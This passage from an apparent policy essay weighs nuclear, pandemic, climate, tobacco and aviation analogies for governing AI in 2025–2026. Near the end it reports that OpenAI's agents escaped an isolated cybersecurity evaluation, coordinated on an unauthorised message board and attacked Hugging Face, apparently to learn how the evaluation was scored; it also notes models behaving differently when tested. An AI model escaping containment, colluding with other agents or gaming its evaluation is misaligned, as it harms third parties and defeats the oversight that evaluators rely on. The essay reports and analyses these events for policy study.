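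Companies can also use chips remotely by renting computing power in another country, whereas nobody can enrich uranium over the internet. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. They also cite Singapore's prosecution of three men in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. (According to a note in their article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part containing both examples, and they edited it.) In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent such chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

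The comparison with fissile material therefore supports only a narrow policy. Governments can use controls on chips to find and slow the largest training projects for some years. They can't expect those controls to work for decades, as controls on plutonium have, unless they keep tightening them.

### Manhattan Projects and mutual sabotage

Others take the Manhattan Project as the model. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, collects these statements and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American policy. She says that the government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and that a crash programme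 leaves little of either.

She does find one useful similarity. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But unlike a missile, which kills when it lands, a released model does damage later, when other people misuse it.

The original Manhattan Project also weakens the case for racing. Its scientists believed they were competing with Germany, but the work continued even after Allied investigators had learned, by late 1944, that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. Secrecy didn't preserve the American lead for long either, because Soviet spies were inside the project. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a study that Hatz reviews, concludes that an AI project with equally tight security would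 leak its main ideas at a similar rate. Rivals would stay close behind, so a team that planned to do its safety research just before the final step would have very little time for it. This is a reason to do safety work early, whether or not a pause should come late.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws on a later period of nuclear history. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower dared to attack because the other would retaliate. The paper describes a similar deterrent for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no country dares to try for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might hack the training run first, and bomb the data centres if that failed.

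MAIM requires much more from intelligence agencies than nuclear deterrence did. A missile launch is easy to recognise, and a country that survives it can retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a country has to sabotage a rival's project before the project succeeds. Its government therefore has to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial training run in time to act, even if the rival has spread the work across several sites or made its breakthrough through better algorithms rather than greater scale. The government may have to act before it is certain, and so risk attacking a harmless project.

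The threat also has to be believable without being likely to start a war. A cyberattack might delay the rival by only a few weeks, while bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be an act of war against a country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on which forms of sabotage count as less escalatory, and building data centres away from cities. Those steps might help, but rivals able to agree on them would already have much of an ordinary arms control agreement.

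Maas drew more modest lessons in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). First, norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, because acquiring it then damages a government's reputation. Second, organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control, as American strategists and scientists did with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Third, complicated systems whose parts react quickly to one another sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, and people can't always step in before the damage is done. Nuclear forces, for example, produced a series of false alarms during the Cold War. Maas argued that military AI will probably have the same weakness, so a promise of "meaningful human control" isn't enough to make it safe.

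None of these lessons depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons. The third may apply more strongly to AI, because software can act much faster than the officers who watched radar screens.

### Critics of the comparison

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control as a category error. Arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief or help with a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference in the model. They also cite history. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles without facing consequences, and the Soviet Union violated arms agreements while American institutions kept the United States in compliance. They want Washington to deny chips, manufacturing equipment, software and cloud access to China and other adversaries, while American and allied companies develop AI as fast as they can.

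Their history leaves out the treaties that worked. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles by 1991, with inspectors on site, although Russia later broke the treaty and the United States withdrew in 2019. Their alternative to an AI treaty also relies on controlling chips, even though they cite chip smuggling as proof that a treaty is unenforceable. Smuggling weakens the case for both an embargo and a treaty, but especially for a treaty. A leaky embargo can still slow a rival down by causing a partial shortage, whereas each side in a treaty gives something up and so needs more confidence that the controls work.

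Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda are less hostile to agreements. In a 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, which Gibbons quotes, they observe that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". AI companies sell their products to the public, whereas nuclear weapons programmes kept theirs. In the notes to their podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda say that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

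The regulation of nuclear power offers models for domestic AI rules. Altman also suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants. Wasil and colleagues, in a 2024 work that Hatz reviews, recommend requiring AI developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance, a central principle of nuclear safety regulation. Another work in the review proposes liability rules like those for reactors, which make the operator responsible for a disaster and require insurance. A government can impose such rules on its own companies without China's consent. But they would be technically harder to apply to AI, because a reactor's designers can calculate how it might fail much better than anyone can for a large AI model.

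Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that cases that differ still teach people what to avoid, and this argument holds up well against these critics. Forecasts based on the comparison hold up less well. One of the main reasons to expect nuclear-style restraint is that a few governments owned the dangerous objects and could decide not to share them, and LaRoche and Panda's point about public release removes that reason.

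Nuclear restraint has itself weakened. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. They think formal arms control for AI may be premature and point to another Cold War tool, confidence-building measures, which reduce danger through openness and communication without requiring either side to give up any weapons.

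### A hotline for AI incidents

The United States and China have started with measures of this kind. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the Trump administration held its first AI dialogue with China in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

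After a summit that month, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) Some people likened the channel to the Cold War's red telephone, but Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

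The United States and the Soviet Union set up the nuclear hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A 1971 agreement settled part of the question Berkowitz raises by requiring each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI incident is harder to define. It may begin inside a private company, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did, and the government may not know about it for days. The company and the government might both prefer to keep it quiet.

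A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. That recent failure may be a better guide to how the new channel will work than the hotline to Moscow.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the leaders' next meeting that the dialogue would also share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, as summarised by Hatz, found that when the United States tried to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing, simple methods were easier to pass on. More complex ones required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because explaining them could reveal secrets about the weapons. A good test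 for dangerous abilities in an AI model could also reveal a lot about the model.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear launches. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the new agreement will work. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control. It mentions neither the military pledge nor the incident channel.

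Even if both governments mean it, the pledge covers only the kind of human control that Maas considered inadequate, and it has no inspections. Neither side gave up anything in the wider competition. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had issued its new limits on chips three days earlier. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

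## What do climate, COVID, tobacco and aviation suggest about the response to warnings?

The nuclear hotline followed a crisis that had terrified both governments. Many people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, an event that does limited harm and frightens everyone into acting. Writers disagree about whether such an event would prompt action.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no event will signal to everyone that it is time to act. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded, even when the smoke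 made them cough. The students acted calm because they didn't want to look frightened.

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. He doesn't expect any AI advance to have the same effect, because people can always argue that it means less than it seems to. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the win mainly showed that chess required less general intelligence than people had supposed. Experts may not notice what is coming either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

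The Fermi story also has a more encouraging side. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not a remote possibility if we may die of it. In August of that year, Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt without waiting for Fermi to be sure.

In an AI Impacts essay replying to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) points out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks concern usually builds through accumulating evidence, argument and a few people willing to look foolish early. American restrictions on ozone-damaging chemicals, for example, followed a 1976 scientific report that existed only because a smaller group was already worried. She also observes that people build alarms, deciding in advance, when nobody is scared, what will count as a reason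 to leave. A government could do the same for AI by writing rules that take effect when a model passes a certain test.

Stefan Schubert is more optimistic. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he argues that forecasters underrate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster once they see it coming, because it is easier to extend a trend than to imagine how everyone will react to it. A prediction of disaster can also prompt the work that prevents it, as may have happened with the Y2K computer bug. Readers offered the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples, but neither his examples nor theirs are a representative sample.

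Schubert later named five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster arrives too fast, people can't tell whether it will happen, it isn't vivid enough to draw attention away from other concerns, rivals are in conflict or each hopes another will deal with it, and the problem is technically harder than it looked. AI plausibly meets all five, so someone can accept that sleepwalk bias is real and still think AI is a case where people sleepwalk.

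### COVID-19 gave both sides evidence

The early response to COVID-19 fits Yudkowsky's account. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, drew three lessons from it in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). Governments had experience of SARS, but didn't adapt what they had learned to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the disease spread in China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu". Krakovna expected the same failures with AI, even if it develops gradually enough to give plenty of warning.

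The response then became enormous. By early April, about half the world's people were under orders or advice to stay at home. American regulators authorised a vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years. *Always Account for Adaptation*, a blog post that supports Schubert's side, says that most people remember the period more for the response than for the disease.

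But the response came late. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* objected that people may react strongly after a danger arrives, but there is little evidence that they coordinate well beforehand. Much of the hard science behind the vaccine was also ready before the pandemic, because researchers had spent years studying messenger RNA and the spike proteins of earlier coronaviruses. An emergency effort to control a dangerous AI system would likewise depend on safety research done beforehand.

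In the Alignment Newsletter in June 2020, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave three reasons to expect a better response to AI than to COVID. The pandemic brought many new problems, whereas he expected the causes of AI misbehaviour to change little as systems improved. Decision-makers would probably have years rather than weeks to respond. And developers can prevent a dangerous AI system from existing, whereas nobody can prevent every new virus.

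His last reason is the strongest. The first is weaker because stockpiling masks was an old problem, and governments failed at that too. The second assumed slower progress than many people at AI companies now expect. Krakovna later noted that governments improved somewhat with practice, generally reacting faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. Even then, Britain and Canada banned some travel after Omicron was already spreading at home.

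COVID also had features that made a late response possible. Infections led to deaths within weeks, hospitals filled visibly, and a government that locked down could soon see whether it had worked. If an AI system's harm is delayed, officials lose that feedback. If people dispute whether AI caused the harm, they may spend the available time arguing. Some harm also can't be undone, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that catastrophes from which humanity never recovers have to be prevented, because nobody is left in a position to learn from the failure.

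### Why ozone was easier than climate

Two environmental treaties show how much the response to a warning depends on the cost of acting. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries agreed to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The United States led the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), using economists' and government estimates of how each would affect Americans.

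| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries taking part | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Montreal's cuts, made by the US alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto | $12 billion | $325 billion |

Americans stood to gain about $170 for each dollar they spent on Montreal and about four cents for each dollar on Kyoto, which placed no limits on China or India. The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars. Most of the Montreal benefit came from preventing skin cancer, including more than five million deaths by 2165, so it depends heavily on the value economists put on a life far in the future. Estimates of climate damage have also risen since, but the gap is too large to be closed by either a lower value on future lives or the higher damage estimates.

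The second row of the table matters most for AI. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if every other country had refused, so it had no reason to wait for them. DuPont, the largest producer, also expected to sell the substitutes. By contrast, if the United States slowed AI development alone, it would bear all the losses, and the benefit would depend on how far behind its rivals were. No company is developing a substitute for advanced AI.

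AI therefore looks more like climate change in what restraint costs and who has to take part. The benefit of restraint could be as large as the Montreal Protocol's or much larger, since avoiding even a small chance of extinction is worth a great deal. But governments don't agree on that chance as they came to agree on the risk of skin cancer from ozone depletion. Some AI risks do resemble ozone depletion. For example, a rule that stopped American companies' agents from attacking other American companies would be worth having even if China didn't copy it.

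### Would an IPCC for AI help?

A body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) can reduce disagreement about a danger, but scientific agreement has not been enough to solve climate change, and the ozone treaty did not depend on it. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess the research, and they approve the summary of each report line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later. Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention in 1992. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60% higher than in 1990. In the case of ozone, governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica.

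The United Nations has created a similar panel for AI. The General Assembly adopted the resolution establishing it in August 2025, and the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) lists that resolution among other UN steps. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel's job is to publish a yearly summary of evidence relevant to policy, without recommending policies.

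In October 2025, the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began publishing updates between its annual editions because the field was moving too fast for yearly reports. The IPCC takes five to eight years over each round, which is workable because the physics of warming doesn't change between reports. An AI panel has to assess systems that developers may replace before it finishes writing. The lack of American support is probably a bigger weakness, since so many of the leading companies are American.

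### Tobacco's doubt and AI's warnings

Scientific panels also have to deal with industries that profit from uncertainty. By 1953 cigarette companies knew of strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Their executives met in New York that December, hired a public relations firm and set up a research committee. The committee paid for real science but steered it away from whether cigarettes killed people. In 1969 an executive at one company wrote that doubt was "our product". Congress required a warning on packets from 1966, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not get the power to regulate cigarettes until 2009.

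In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared this history with technology companies' support for universities. Among computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, 52% had received money directly from large technology companies. The share was 58% in the much smaller group who had published on the ethics of AI. These figures show that many of the people whom governments ask for advice depend on the industry, but not that the money changed anyone's findings. Computer scientists also have ordinary reasons to work with these companies, such as access to their computers.

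AI differs most clearly from tobacco in what executives say about their products. Amodei and other AI executives have said roughly that theirs might kill everyone, which no cigarette company's chief executive went on television to say in the 1950s. Such warnings could partly be a way to advertise how powerful the product is, or to invite rules that smaller rivals can't afford, but they still make it harder for the industry to deny the danger later.

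The industry also fights regulation in more familiar ways. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict state rules on AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. AI companies have not formed the kind of united front that tobacco companies kept for decades.

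Social media may be a better guide to what happens without a united front or a clear cause of death. Researchers still disagree about how much it harms teenagers. By the time parents and legislators were seriously worried, billions of people used the platforms and the companies had built their businesses around holding attention. The European Union passed its main law on platforms in 2022, and Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025, more than twenty years after Facebook opened in 2004. Collingridge's problem applies here too, and AI chatbots have spread faster than social media did.

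### Learning from crashes and proving safety first

Aviation has probably learned more from its failures than any other industry. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board can demand evidence, and it is independent of both the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By law, nobody can use its accident reports in a lawsuit for damages, so investigators can concentrate on the cause and leave blame to the courts.

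Pilots also report mistakes that caused no deaths. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people aboard died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

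AI has no incident reporting system as good as aviation's. The World Internet Conference report says that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but the OECD database behind those figures relies on news stories. It misses incidents that companies keep private, and some of the increase must come from greater press interest. Protected reporting would be fairly easy to copy. The rest of aviation's approach would be harder to copy, because thousands of nearly identical aircraft fly for decades, while AI models change every few months, so a lesson from one may not apply to the next. Aviation also learned from crashes that killed at most a few hundred people at a time.

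Drug regulation is meant to identify dangers before a drug reaches the public. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a company could start selling if the agency didn't object in time. Then thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. In October 1962 Congress also required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval, which the agency withholds if the evidence is inadequate.

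These are two of the clearest cases of a warning shot leading to a law. But Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill was already before Congress when the thalidomide story reached the American public in July 1962. The bill had been losing support until the scandal revived it, and it became law within three months. A warning shot seems to work much better when a bill is already written.

Putting the burden of proof on the maker is harder with AI than with drugs. A trial can measure whether a drug works for its stated use, but a general-purpose model has no such list of uses. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, considers a single "FDA for AI systems" completely impractical and prefers to leave software to the regulators of each sector, as happens with aircraft and medical devices. That makes sense for a model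 that reads X-rays, but it leaves a gap for dangers that belong to no sector, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed rules modelled on the FAA that would cover those dangers. Outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable, and companies would have to report safety incidents promptly. Until then his company, Anthropic, had mostly supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including those in California and New York. Amodei said the evidence had changed, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

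Amodei's plan is less strict on companies than drug law, because the government would have to find an unacceptable risk before it could stop a model. The plan could also repeat a failure of aviation, because it would allow private testers, though the government would authorise and inspect them. The FAA let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei was more cautious about a general pause. He told ABC News that people should "be willing to at least try", but that every relevant developer, including those in rival countries, would have to agree and allow checks, according to Leath (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*.

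### What happened after a warning shot in 2026

A good test of these expectations came a month later, in July 2026. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI itself called this a "warning shot". An August investigation by the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

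Schubert had predicted a strong reaction to this kind of event. In a comment quoted in Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), he argued that an AI accident would alarm people more than an oil spill, because everyone understands oil spills and nobody expects them to become more powerful each year. OpenAI's pause in training and Amodei's pacing plan suggest he was largely right about the industry. Executives who discuss the risk in public, and the staff who signed that summer's petition, don't fit Yudkowsky's picture of people too embarrassed to mention the smoke.

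The wider public may have noticed less. *Warning Shots*, a 2026 forum post, compares AI progress to a racing car that looks much the same to spectators at 150 mph as at 400. Similarly, most people could easily miss an attack by software on a platform they have never used.

METR's investigation was the closest equivalent to an air-crash inquiry, and it was published much faster than most of those are. But METR is a private organisation that can't compel companies to give evidence, and no law keeps its report out of court. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful, but also to tell future investigators less.

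Lawsuits eventually changed the tobacco industry. State governments began suing in the mid-1990s, obtained millions of pages of internal documents, and won a settlement worth more than $200 billion in 1998. The settlement came more than forty years after evidence linked smoking to lung cancer. If California's case reveals OpenAI's internal records, they could matter more than any damages.

The federal government did less. The White House accord in September was voluntary, and on 30 November Amodei was still asking for binding legislation. In 1962, Congress had acted on thalidomide in less than three months. In both cases a proposal was ready before the scandal, but Americans had seen photographs of children injured by thalidomide, and the Hugging Face attack produced no comparable images. AI companies, whose technology was popular and very profitable, also had more to lose than the makers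 of one sedative.

Voters were much more willing to act against data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The news site Capital B reported that opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Amodei had argued in June that hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. He may be right about some voters, but a higher electricity bill is a good enough reason to oppose a data centre even without that anxiety.

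These votes fit the ozone case better than the fire alarm. Residents could see the harm, they expected to bear it themselves, and a town could protect itself without waiting for other towns to agree. Enough local bans could slow construction of the data centers that AI companies need, even if few voters had extinction or runaway agents in mind. But a company turned away by one town can still build in another, and the votes did not require safety tests for the models that run in the data centers.
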